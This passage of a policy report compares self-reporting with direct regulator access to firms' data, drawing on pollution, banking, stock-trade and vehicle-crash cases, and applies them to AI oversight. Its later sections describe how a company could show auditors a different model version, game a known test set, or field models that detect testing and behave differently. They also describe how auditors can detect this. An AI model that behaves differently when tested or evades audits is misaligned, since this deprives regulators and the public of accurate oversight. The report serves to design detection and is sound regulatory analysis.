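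Accurate data can help people protect themselves even if the regulator does nothing. Residents who know the air is dirty, for example, can wear masks. After Chinese cities automated their air pollution monitors, online searches for face masks and air filters went up.

### What carries over to AI

Some facts about an AI system in use can be recorded automatically, as sulphur dioxide emissions and bets are, without anyone exercising judgement at the time. Software can record which version of a model gave an answer, how many requests it received, whether a filter blocked one, and which commands an AI agent ran. The pollution studies suggest that automatic records of such events would be more reliable than a summary written months later, as long as the company can't easily interfere with the recording. Incomplete coverage would still be a problem, as it is for Tesla, whose telemetry does not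 capture every crash.

Other facts resemble a bank's estimate of loan defaults because they depend on definitions and models that the company usually chooses. These include how many answers were harmful, how dangerous a model's hacking skills are, and whether an agent was "out of control". If fines or permission to release a model depended on the result, a company might drift towards lenient choices without anyone deciding to lie. Bank supervisors can check an estimate against whether loans default within a year, but often no later event will show AI regulators whether a company labelled a chatbot's answer correctly.

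Regulators could partly address this problem by regularly testing a company's harm classifier, much as American power plants test their monitors with a known gas. A regulator could prepare a few thousand chatbot answers that independent experts had already judged, and have the classifier score them. The test could exclude answers on which the experts disagreed. If the classifier caught 80% of the harmful answers in January and 60% in February, the regulator would know that a drop in reported harm was at least partly due to the classifier missing more of it. However, the company might learn to recognise the test set and treat it differently, as Volkswagen's engine software did with emissions tests.

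Random audits, which seem to have worked on fishing boats, are harder to apply to chatbots because harmful answers are rare. In the earlier example, only one logged answer in 10,000 was harmful, so an auditor who read 10,000 answers at random would expect to find one, and would have to read a million to find 100. It would be more efficient to sample heavily from answers that the classifier scored just below its threshold and lightly from the rest, but the auditor's sample would then depend partly on the company's own classifier.

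Outside evidence would be more useful than a larger sample. Satellites, borrowers' defaults and volunteers' lists of videos exposed errors that nobody could have found by studying the suspect data alone. For AI, the nearest equivalents are complaints, business customers' records, and the logs of companies that AI agents attack, such as Hugging Face. This evidence is patchy, and no outside source covers every chatbot daily.

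An AI regulator that gets better data should expect reported incidents to rise at first. Reported dolphin captures in New Zealand rose about sixfold, although boats were probably not catching more dolphins. A company that starts logging its agents' behaviour properly may report several times as many incidents as a careless competitor. If the regulator treats the increase as a sign of misconduct, other companies will learn to look less carefully for incidents.

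## When does a firm gain by misleading its regulator?

A firm that finds a breach of the rules in its own records can report it to the regulator or stay silent. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models this choice with a penalty R for a firm that reports the breach. If the firm stays silent, the authority finds the breach with probability p, and the firm then pays a larger penalty F. The expected fine for staying silent is therefore p × F, and a firm that cares only about expected fines will report if R is lower than that.

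Suppose the fine for a concealed breach, F, is €15 million. If the authority finds one concealed breach in ten, concealment costs the firm €1.5 million on average, so reporting saves money only if the penalty for a reported breach, R, is below €1.5 million. If the authority finds half of them, reporting saves money as long as R is below €7.5 million. A firm facing a reporting penalty of €3 million would therefore report the breach only in the second case.

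A lower penalty for firms that confess need not encourage breaches. If R equals p × F, a firm that breaks the rule expects to pay the same as it would without self-reporting. The authority no longer has to investigate the firms that confess. Kaplow and Shavell think the discounts for confessing are often too small in practice. When the authority finds only one breach in ten, the discount has to be at least 90%.

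Raising R can even backfire. Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences?*, found that, under conditions they consider plausible, lower fines for breaking a pollution limit can lead more self-reporting firms to comply. Heyes (1998), in *Making Things Stick*, explains that a higher fine for pollution gives firms less reason to report honestly, so pollution can rise.

Arun Malik's 1993 model is less favourable to self-reporting. It assumes that collecting fines costs money and that inspectors make mistakes. *Optimal Monitoring to Implement Clean Technologies When Pollution Is Random* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2007) says that self-reporting does not necessarily make regulation cheaper under these assumptions. The authority has to collect a payment from every firm that confesses, including those it would never have caught.

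Kaplow and Shavell give a formula for weighing the investigation costs that confessions save against the cost of collecting more fines. Suppose an investigation costs €200,000 and collecting a fine costs €50,000. If the authority investigates one firm in ten, each confession saves an average of €20,000 in investigation costs but adds €45,000 in collection costs. If it investigates half of all firms, each confession saves €100,000 and adds €25,000. Self-reporting is therefore most valuable when investigations are expensive and frequent. Investigations of AI firms would probably be expensive, since officials might have to read thousands of conversations or test a model for weeks.

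### How direct access changes the odds

Direct access makes silence riskier by raising p. An authority that inspects one firm in ten each year might read records from all of them. But p would still be below 1, because the records may not contain the breach and officials may not recognise it. Kaplow and Shavell allow for investigations that miss breaches. If the authority examines every firm but its data reveal only half of the breaches, p is effectively 0.5 and the threshold for R is €7.5 million.

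An average of 0.5 can also hide large differences. The chatbot company from the earlier example knows that a tenth of its traffic isn't logged. A feed of its logs doesn't make a breach in that tenth any more likely to be detected. Kaplow and Shavell mention that some people don't confess, even when the penalties are well designed, partly because they know their own chance of being caught is low. A company with a live feed might therefore promptly report everything the feed would have revealed anyway, and nothing else.

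The authority could get the same effect by raising F. A penalty of €75 million with a 10% chance of detection deters concealment as much as €15 million with a 50% chance, and it costs less than building a data feed. But a start-up with €5 million in the bank can't pay €75 million, so the larger penalty would not deter it. Very large penalties are also dangerous when investigators make mistakes. Kaplow and Shavell point out that if a scheme works perfectly, every guilty firm confesses, so the only firms punished for concealment are innocent. This is a serious concern for AI, because a company and an official can honestly disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was harmful.

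Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo study which firms an authority should inspect. In their model, firms pay a tax on the pollution they report and a penalty on any hidden pollution that an inspector finds. If the tax is €1,000 a tonne and the penalty is €10,000, a 10% chance of inspection is enough to remove the gain from hiding pollution, and further inspections waste money. They also find that the cheapest policy is to inspect only the firms that report less than a certain amount of pollution.

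For AI, that would mean paying most attention to companies that report few incidents for their size. Official compliance rates can also be misleading. Heyes notes that a firm counts as compliant unless inspectors have shown otherwise, so the published rate can rise when an authority cuts its inspections.

### What the fines leave out

A company that cared only about fines would have little reason to hide an incident in California. Reporting one does not by itself bring a fine, though the report could reveal that the company broke its own safety framework. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. If companies still stay silent, they probably fear other consequences, such as an investigation, a lawsuit or bad publicity. If these would cost a company more than $1 million, the fine alone would not persuade it to report,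 even if it were certain to be caught.

Concern for its reputation can make a company either less or more likely to report a breach. Suppose news of a breach costs the company €2 million in lost business, whether the company or the authority reveals it. With a €15 million fine and a 10% chance of detection, silence costs €1.7 million on average, so the company would keep quiet even if the reporting penalty, R, were zero. Now suppose a cover-up angers customers much more, so that a company caught in one loses €30 million in business. Silence then costs €4.5 million on average, and the company would report if R were below €2.5 million.

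Companies can also avoid choosing between reporting and concealing breaches by not looking for them. Suppose the law fines a company €1 million for a breach it reports, €15 million for one it conceals and €3 million for one it failed to notice. If the chance of detection is 10%, reporting costs €1 million, while concealment costs an average of €1.5 million and ignorance only €300,000. The company would report a breach if it knew about one, but it is better off not knowing. If direct access raises the chance of detection to 50%, the average cost of ignorance rises to €1.5 million, and looking becomes worthwhile as long as it is cheap.

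Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) study environmental self-audits, which commentators think firms conduct too rarely because they fear that regulators will use the findings against them. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose setting fines according to how hard a firm looked for violations. A regulator often can't observe that effort, so they suggest using visible signs of it. An AI company's own systems could provide some of these signs, such as the hours its monitoring software ran and the number of flagged answers its reviewers read. A regulator could then treat a company that searched hard and found 50 incidents more leniently than one that hardly searched and found two.

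The simple model also treats a firm as one person, but a manager who has to sign an embarrassing report may lose a bonus or a job, while the shareholders would pay any later fine. Other employees may be more willing to talk. If ten people know about a hidden incident, and each independently has a 5% chance of telling the authority, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Protecting whistleblowers may therefore raise p more cheaply than a data feed, especially for breaches that leave no trace in the logs.

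### Looking good on the right day

A firm can also mislead its regulator with accurate figures if it knows when the regulator will look. Banks do this through *window dressing*, temporarily improving their accounts just before a reporting date. Suppose a bank has €20 billion of capital and usually holds €500 billion of assets, a ratio of 4%. If it lets €50 billion of short-term loans run out on the last day of the quarter and makes new ones the following week, it can truthfully report a ratio of 4.4%. Validation checks won't catch this because the reported figure is correct. Supervisors can deal with this by asking for an average of daily figures.

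American cities have done something similar with air pollution. Between 2001 and 2013, 42% of the country's particulate pollution monitors sampled only every sixth day, and the EPA published the dates in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data to compare those days with the days in between. Pollution was 1.6% lower on the monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

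The gap was over 7% in counties whose recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero in the same counties after a period of clean air. It did not appear around monitors that took samples every day, and it disappeared when a monitor was shut down. These comparisons make it unlikely that the weather or some other natural cause explains the gap.

Factories probably did not act entirely alone. The EPA penalises whole counties for dirty air, so local governments have a reason to help. Zou found that cities were 10% more likely to issue a public warning, asking people to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running. The air really was cleaner on those days, and the monitors measured it correctly, but the readings were misleading about the other five days.

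A continuous feed covers every day unless someone switches it off. After studying the suspicious monitor in Jersey City, *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* tested more than 1,300 others across the United States and found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. These areas are a small part of the country, but the finding suggests that a regulator should check whether gaps in an AI company's feed coincide with incidents or new releases.

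Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced emissions while the test lasted, so the company did not need to know when a test would take place. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides. The laboratories' instruments worked properly, and testing the cars there more often would have given the same wrong result. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust gases during normal driving.

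Direct access creates a different temptation, to keep problems out of the regulator's view. Chinese cities, for example, concentrated on cleaning the air near the monitors. Heyes notes that firms can also make themselves harder to inspect. American inspectors often have to start by measuring pollution from outside a factory's fence, with instruments that may be less accurate at a distance, so a factory could buy the surrounding land to keep them farther away. An AI company whose logs go straight to a regulator has a similar reason to keep fewer logs. Rules about what a company must record therefore matter more once the regulator can read the records.

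### Who pays the auditor?

An outside auditor can check a firm's reports, but most auditors depend on the firm for their income. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire auditors, who visit three times a year to measure emissions. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit the same factory for only three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. Yet factories could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

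Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 factories and randomly chose half of them for a two-year trial with four changes:

- The factory had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
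- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning the factory.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a factory's pollution was within the limit, often just below it. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that their incentives mattered more than their personal honesty. The factories in the trial also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties.

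Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped, and they warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. China's pollution monitoring suggests that central payment is not enough by itself, because cities could still win over the monitoring firms by giving them other work.

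AI companies may have similar influence over evaluators they don't pay, because an evaluator that depends on a company for access to its next model has a reason not to offend it. The European Commission can avoid part of this problem by choosing its own experts and checking their financial ties to AI companies. Laws that require audits of AI companies, such as Illinois's, would be stronger if they also prevented companies from choosing their auditors and had someone else repeat a random sample of the tests. Repeating tests may be harder for an AI model than for a factory chimney, because a model's answers vary and the company may have updated it since the first test.

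### When the auditor sees a different system

A company that gives a regulator a special interface for testing its AI system could connect that interface to a different version from the one the public uses. The difference may be innocent, for example if the company updates the public version first, or it may be a way to pass the audit. Researchers call this *fairwashing* when the company does it to hide discrimination.

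*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows that a regulator cannot detect that a firm has given it a different version of its software to test if the interface is its only source of information. Suppose a bank's software approves 50% of men and 35% of women for loans, but the version that the regulator tests approves 50% and 40%. In the tested version, the impact ratio (women's approval rate divided by men's) is 0.8, which just meets the rule of thumb for discrimination cases. Even a million queries would only make the regulator more certain that the bank complied.

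To detect misleading data, the regulator needs a second source that the company doesn't control, such as the answers ordinary users get. The current version of the paper gives the example of TikTok, whose official API did not match its public interface during the 2024 European elections. Researchers noticed only because they could compare the two.

The second source can help detect manipulation even if it contains some errors. In one test on a standard dataset, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated an auditor who had to guess people's gender from their names and was right 94.2% of the time. Comparing the two sources on 127 of the auditor's 750 queries was enough to detect manipulation 70% of the time.

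Even if the company is honest, an auditor who guesses wrong 5.8% of the time should expect about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons. If the company has altered a tenth of the answers, the expected number rises to about 19. The auditor therefore needs to learn the error rate of the guesses from a source other than the company. If the company persuaded the auditor that the rate was 15%, 19 mismatches would look normal.

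A regulator can also ask questions whose right answers it already knows. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers a regulator that has collected posts that a social media platform's moderation software clearly ought to allow. A platform that changes its answers to look fair will probably get some of these wrong. The more unfairness it has to hide, the more answers it must change, and the easier it is to catch. Small amounts of unfairness can escape notice because the regulator has to tolerate the mistakes an honest platform would make.

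This works only if the regulator keeps its examples secret. A platform that knew them could always choose answers that looked both fair and honest. A regulator that tests a harm classifier on pre-judged chatbot answers would also need to keep those answers secret. The paper also finds that a platform can cheat more easily when it sees all the questions at once. A regulator could send its questions gradually, among ordinary traffic, though it might then need the company's permission or a legal power to test without notice.

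Both papers study systems that give yes-or-no answers. Chatbots are harder to check because the same model can answer the same question differently each time, so one mismatch proves nothing. An auditor could ask each question many times through both the audit interface and an ordinary account, then test whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance. If the auditor also had the model's weights, it could run its own copy and compare that with the public service. The auditor would still have to rule out legitimate differences, such as filters or instructions that the company adds to the public version. Attestation, cryptographic evidence of which model is running, could be a more direct check.

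Some models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, even if the company did nothing to encourage it. Comparing two sets of test questions would not reveal this if the model identified both as tests, so the regulator would also need evidence from real conversations.

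## What does each model cost, and who pays?

Every way of supervising a firm costs both the firm and the authority money. The costs include building the reporting system, running it, updating it when the rules change, and storing and analysing the data. Self-reporting and direct access divide these costs differently between the firm and the authority.

| Cost | Self-reports | Direct access |
|---|---|---|
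| Building | Forms, instructions and each firm's calculations | A data dictionary, extraction software, a secure store and tests |
| Running | Staff time every reporting period | Mostly computing and storage, which grow with the number of records |
| Changing a rule | A new form, and a new calculation at every firm | Little if the records already hold the answer; otherwise new software at every firm |
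| The authority's own work | Checking and reading figures | Securing records and calculating the figures |

Suppose a bank supervisor wants to know how much banks have lent to hotels. If it collects only totals, it has to design a form, and every bank has to program a new calculation. If it already has loan-by-loan records that list each borrower's industry, an analyst can add up the hotel loans in an afternoon. But if the records leave out the industry, every bank has to add a field to its software and perhaps ask its customers for the information.

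### What banks spend on reports

The usual estimates of what conventional reporting costs banks date from 2019. Crisanto and colleagues cite McKinsey's estimate of £2–4.5 billion a year for British banks and the European Commission's estimate of 1.2–2.2% of total operating costs. For a bank that spends €500 million a year on operations, the Commission's range comes to €6–11 million.

These figures are rough. The top of McKinsey's range is more than twice the bottom, and banks have since faced new rules and bought better software, so the cost today could be higher or lower. The figures also don't measure how much banks would save under direct access, since a bank would still have to keep its records accurate and in the right format.

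Some of the cost looks avoidable. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU adopted more than 40 pieces of financial legislation, which created many new reporting requirements. Crisanto and colleagues add that some authorities have no central office in charge of data, so each team designs its own forms. Banks then send similar information several times, on forms that are of little use beyond their original purpose.

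### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The US stock market offers an unusually well-documented example of what granular data collection costs. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, shares lost nearly $1 trillion within minutes, and regulators had no single record of trading across all the exchanges. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the US markets, told the exchanges and FINRA, a private body that supervises brokers, to build one.

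The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database that tracks every order for a share or option from when a broker receives it until it is executed or cancelled. Exchanges and brokers send their records to the database, and regulators can search it for individual orders without asking a firm for a report.

| In 2016 dollars | Forecast in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Building | $37.5–65 million | $58.6 million from April 2019, by the SEC's count |
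| Running, per year | $36.5–55 million | $168 million in 2024, the most expensive year |
| Records per year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |

A federal appeals court and the SEC disagree about whether the Consolidated Audit Trail cost more to build than forecast. In *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Brasher (2025) wrote that building the system had cost $518 million by the end of 2022, nearly eight times the highest forecast. The SEC replied in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) that the building cost was within the forecast.

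The court's total and the SEC's own figure for the building cost are both somewhat misleading. The SEC's yearly accounts show about $423 million in running costs up to the end of 2022, so most of the court's total was probably not for building. The SEC's own figure apparently leaves out a $75 million write-off in 2019. Including it would raise the building cost to about $130 million, twice the top forecast.

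Running costs reached three times the top forecast because the database took in more than ten times as many records as planned, so each record cost less than a third of what the forecast implied. Cloud hosting accounted for 66–75% of the running costs. In early 2024, the price quotes that professional options traders constantly update made up 63% of the database. An authority that wants to control its costs should therefore first check which records are most numerous and whether it needs them all.

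The database also made up only a small part of the expected cost. *The CAT’s nine lives could be up*, an article from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, cites an official estimate of $2.4 billion to launch the system and $1.7 billion a year for reporting. Since the SEC expected the database to cost at most $65 million to build, nearly all of the $2.4 billion must have been for firms' own systems. Critics asked the SEC to survey firms' actual reporting costs before it approved a new funding plan in 2026, but it declined because the plan would not change those costs.

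### Who pays for the database

In 2023 the SEC approved a plan that split the bill for each trade three ways, between the buyer's broker, the seller's broker, and the exchange or FINRA. The exchanges and FINRA could ask to pass their third on to brokers as well, though only FINRA asked to pass on its whole share. Brokers had only a non-voting advisory committee, while the exchanges and FINRA controlled the budget. Brasher pointed out that this gave them little reason to keep costs down. The court struck down the plan in July 2025, partly for this reason and partly because the SEC had relied on its 2016 cost analysis.

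The SEC approved a similar three-way split in March 2026 but barred new fees that directly pass the exchanges' share on to brokers. Brokers' payments will end after March 2028 unless the SEC acts again. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), opponents have challenged the new plan in court.

The SEC and the exchanges have found large savings. The exchanges initially approved a budget of $248 million for 2025, but only about $156 million for 2026. Cloud costs fell by 20% between 2024 and 2025 even though the number of messages rose by nearly half, which suggests that the system had been more expensive than necessary. Further changes in March 2026 cap spending and allow the operators to delete data older than three years and process records more slowly. regalert.today's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026)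 puts the savings at $50–70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, plus another $19–24 million.

Some cuts moved work elsewhere. After privacy objections, the SEC stopped requiring customers' names and addresses in the audit trail, so officials now have to ask the broker who placed a suspicious order, often through an older system of electronic requests known as "blue sheets". The SEC made 3,722 of these requests in 2014 and 5,109 in 2024, and expects the number to rise. The audit trail let FINRA retire an older database in 2021, but it has not replaced individual requests.

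In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the plan would save more than $100 million a year and that Congress would fund the system. Exchanges and brokers would still report much the same data, and they can comment on the proposal until 25 January 2027 (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). The campaign group Better Markets wants the SEC to secure funding before it takes control (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system*, 2026).

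Taxpayers might not pay much. The law already requires the SEC to recover its budget through fees on the exchanges, which charge brokers, who charge their customers. The main change would be that the agency asking for the data would also have to justify the cost to Congress.

### Savings that arrive late

The case for granular data is that a firm could send each fact once, in one format, for several authorities to use. Nine US financial regulators together run more than 500 separate information collections, according to *Regulatory Reporting Reform* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A 2022 law requires the nine to agree on common data standards, such as a single way to write a date or identify a company.

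Other countries have cut duplication sharply. According to a white paper cited by GAO, the Netherlands reduced the number of different data items that organisations report to government from about 200,000 to 4,500 in roughly a decade. Australia went from 35,000 reporting terms to 7,000 in six years. These counts of definitions don't measure how much money was saved, because a bank may spend more on calculating one difficult figure than on a hundred easy ones.

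Agreeing on standards is slow. The American regulators had to publish a joint rule by December 2024 and still had not done so in May 2026. The people GAO interviewed expected costs to start high and fall over time. They expected the most difficulty for small towns, which have few staff but file reports when they issue bonds. Organisations might also have to relabel their data whenever the requirements change.

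The European Central Bank (ECB) is doing the same with euro-area banks. Its Integrated Reporting Framework would combine several sets of statistical requirements, including detailed data on loans. The ECB expects this to reduce overlap and make later changes cheaper, according to its *Integrated Reporting Framework (IReF)*. It began studying the costs and benefits in 2020, but full operation isn't due until late 2029, according to BANKING.VISION's *IReF*. The first official reporting will include a year of running old and new systems in parallel, so banks' costs will probably rise before they fall.

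Banks also disagree with the ECB about how much detail is worth collecting. The ECB's *Complementary cost-benefit assessment of the Integrated Reporting Framework* (2024) reports that banks opposed splitting the outstanding amount of each loan into its components. They saw some benefit in tracking changes to the codes that identify loans, but also a cost. It makes sense to have this argument before anyone writes the software, because the American audit trail shows how expensive it can be to find out afterwards that some records aren't needed.

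In 2020 the Bank of England studied pulling data directly from banks, partly in response to McKinsey's estimate. In 2021 the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, chose to start with common data standards, clearer instructions and better coordination between collections. This was probably sensible on cost grounds, because a pull system replaces only the last step of reporting, which is fairly cheap. Banks would still have to find the right data in old systems and convert it.

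Much of the cost is fixed, so it takes up a larger share of a small firm's budget. Suppose extraction software costs £500,000 regardless of a firm's size. That is 0.01% of annual operating costs for a bank that spends £5 billion, but 5% for a building society that spends £10 million. Crisanto and colleagues report that some authorities offer grants or technical help, or simplify reporting for smaller firms.

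### Estimates for the AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification. Companies using such a system would spend €5,000–8,000 a year on human oversight. The supporting study, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, added that a provider without a quality management system would pay €193,000–330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

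Setting up the quality management system would take 10–17% of a year's revenue for a small provider with sales of €2 million, but a negligible share for a large AI laboratory. Many established companies, such as makers of medical devices, already have one.

Critics thought the Commission's estimates were too low. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put the total cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers replied that this was exaggerated, partly because companies already do some of what the law requires. All these estimates predate ChatGPT and the Act's rules for general-purpose models. They also leave out the cost of a permanent data feed, because the Act does not require one.

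### What a feed from AI companies might cost

The American audit trail cost about $1 per million records to run in 2024, which gives a rough basis for estimating the cost of storing and processing AI records. Suppose a large laboratory's chatbot gives 3 billion answers a day, or about 1.1 trillion a year. If each record contained only a few facts, such as the time, the model version and whether a filter blocked the answer, the same rate would come to about $1 million a year. Full conversations contain far more data. If each cost 100 times as much to handle, the total would be over $100 million a year.

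A large laboratory could easily afford the first amount and could also afford the second, though it might object. It already keeps many of these records for its own use, so its main extra costs would be converting them to the authority's format, removing private information and keeping the feed working as its products change. Maintaining the feed could be a continual expense because AI companies update their products often. Changes to the authority's data model would add to that expense, as they did for Holland Casino.

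A small deployer's costs depend little on the number of records. A recruitment agency whose AI tool ranks 2,000 applicants a month would have almost nothing to store, but would still have to pay someone to build and maintain a connection. It would usually be cheaper for the tool's provider to build one connection for all its customers. But the provider may not know whom the agency hired, so the authority would have to ask the agency when it needed that information. An exemption for small firms, like the revenue threshold in California's law, would save more money, but the authority would not see how those firms use AI.

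The authority would need staff more than storage. Software can count blocked answers cheaply, but officials would have to read a sample of conversations to judge whether the filter worked. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission expected each EU country to need 1 to 25 full-time staff to supervise the whole Act, depending on what it already had. A country near the bottom of that range could not also run a live feed. It could avoid most of the storage cost by leaving the records in a vault at the company, as the French and Dutch gambling authorities do. It would still need analysts, though, and the Dutch authority still had to expand its own storage.

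Charging AI companies for the whole system would be politically easy, but an authority that doesn't pay for data has little reason to stop collecting what it doesn't use. If the companies instead ran a shared database and set its budget, they might save money by deleting records the authority needs. A reasonable compromise would be for each company to pay for its own connection and for the authority to pay for storage and analysis from a fixed budget. If a levy on the largest developers funded that budget, the authority would have to choose between collecting more types of data and hiring more analysts.

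## What have automated vehicles shown about crash reports and telemetry?

Car regulators already receive both crash reports and telemetry. In the United States, companies must report individual crashes that involve driving software. They often learn of these crashes from telemetry, which many cars send to their manufacturer over the mobile network, but the government does not receive that data automatically. In China, manufacturers forward live data from electric vehicles to a national platform.

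American rules distinguish two kinds of driving software. *Driver assistance*, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but a person must supervise it constantly. An *automated driving system*, such as the software in a driverless taxi, does all the driving, at least under some conditions.

### The American reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, issued a Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021. Until then, NHTSA had few sources of timely information about crashes, and these varied by manufacturer. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It applies only to companies that NHTSA names, which numbered 106 in May 2026 and included carmakers, robotaxi operators and software suppliers.

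| What happened in the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital for treatment | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| An airbag went off | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle had to be towed, but none of the above | No report | Report within 5 days |
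| Property damage only | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car crashed alone or struck something |

A crash counts if the software was on at any point from 30 seconds before impact until the crash ended, or if someone tried to switch it on in that time. Without the 30-second window, a crash could go uncounted because the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment.

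The deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the allegation. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost it up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA relaxed several requirements in 2025. Companies previously had to report some crashes within a day and file every month even with no crashes to report. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will now make 9,574 filings a year and spend 19,208 hours on them, down from 31,319 hours under the old rules. Consumer Reports criticised the decision to stop collecting reports of driver-assistance crashes in which the car had to be towed but nobody went to hospital and no airbag went off.

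The end of the monthly "nothing to report" filing may also matter. Under the old rule, a company with no crashes had to say so, and NHTSA could penalise it if that was untrue. Now, when a company files nothing, it is unclear whether it had no crashes or failed to report them. There was similar ambiguity about the New York employers that posted no hiring audit.

The reports do help NHTSA find dangerous defects. In October 2024, four reports led the agency to investigate whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a more advanced driver-assistance product, could handle glare, fog and dust. The investigation covers about 2.4 million cars.

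### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA by video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. They tried to show a video, but technical difficulties kept the part with the dragging from playing. The written report Cruise filed that afternoon also left out the dragging, although it was supposed to cover events after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day.

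A second report on 11 October also omitted the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November, a month after the crash, according to NHTSA's consent order with the company.

On the day NHTSA received Cruise's report, it also had the video showing what the report omitted. Direct access to Cruise's cameras would have provided that video only slightly sooner. The video made the omission easy to prove, but only if someone watched it to the end and compared it with the report. An official could do that for one serious crash, but not for each of thousands of filings.

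Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. It admitted to providing a false record, and prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks a three-year agreement. SFist (2024) reports that California's Public Utilities Commission fined it another $112,500. These penalties total about $2.1 million, which is small for a subsidiary of General Motors.

Losing its permission to operate must have hurt Cruise more. Fortune (2024) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's licence, and that the company suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. But the state also considered the cars a danger to the public, so the false report was not the only reason for these losses.

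The consent order also required Cruise to report how many vehicles it was running, how far they had travelled, its software updates and its traffic citations, according to GM Authority's *GM's Cruise To Pay $1.5M Penalty* (2024). NHTSA does not routinely ask other companies for this information.

### Crashes that Tesla didn't hear about

Tesla's problem was different, because it may not have known about many crashes. NHTSA investigated Autopilot from 2022 to 2024 and reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that it was in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Using videos and data logs, NHTSA found that the hazard had often been visible for at least five seconds, long enough for an attentive driver to react. Tesla recalled the software in December 2023.

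NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), published when the investigation closed, explains why nobody could calculate Autopilot's true crash rate. For the most part, Tesla's cars report a crash automatically only if it sets off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. The car also needs a mobile signal and an antenna that still works after the impact. Tesla could therefore miss minor crashes that triggered no message and very severe ones that left the car unable to send it.

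In national data for 2021, airbags went off in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. If Autopilot crashes followed the same pattern, Tesla might get no automatic notice of most of the other 82%. This is a rough guide, not a measurement of how many crashes Tesla detects. Seat-belt tensioners can fire without an airbag, and people may use Autopilot on faster roads than average. However, NHTSA did find Autopilot crashes that Tesla's telemetry had missed.

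A recorder inside the car can preserve evidence when the car can't transmit it. NHTSA's investigators used such recorders. A 2021 United Nations regulation requires one in cars with automated lane-keeping, to store when the system was on and when it prompted the driver to take over. But somebody still has to know about the crash and retrieve the data.

Most other manufacturers that NHTSA questioned had less telemetry than Tesla and relied mainly on customers to report crashes. The manufacturer with the best monitoring can therefore look the most dangerous, and so might a careful AI company. NHTSA looked at how the crashes happened rather than just comparing the number of reports. It concluded that Tesla's better telemetry did not fully explain why its crash reports differed from other companies'.

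### Reports that came months late

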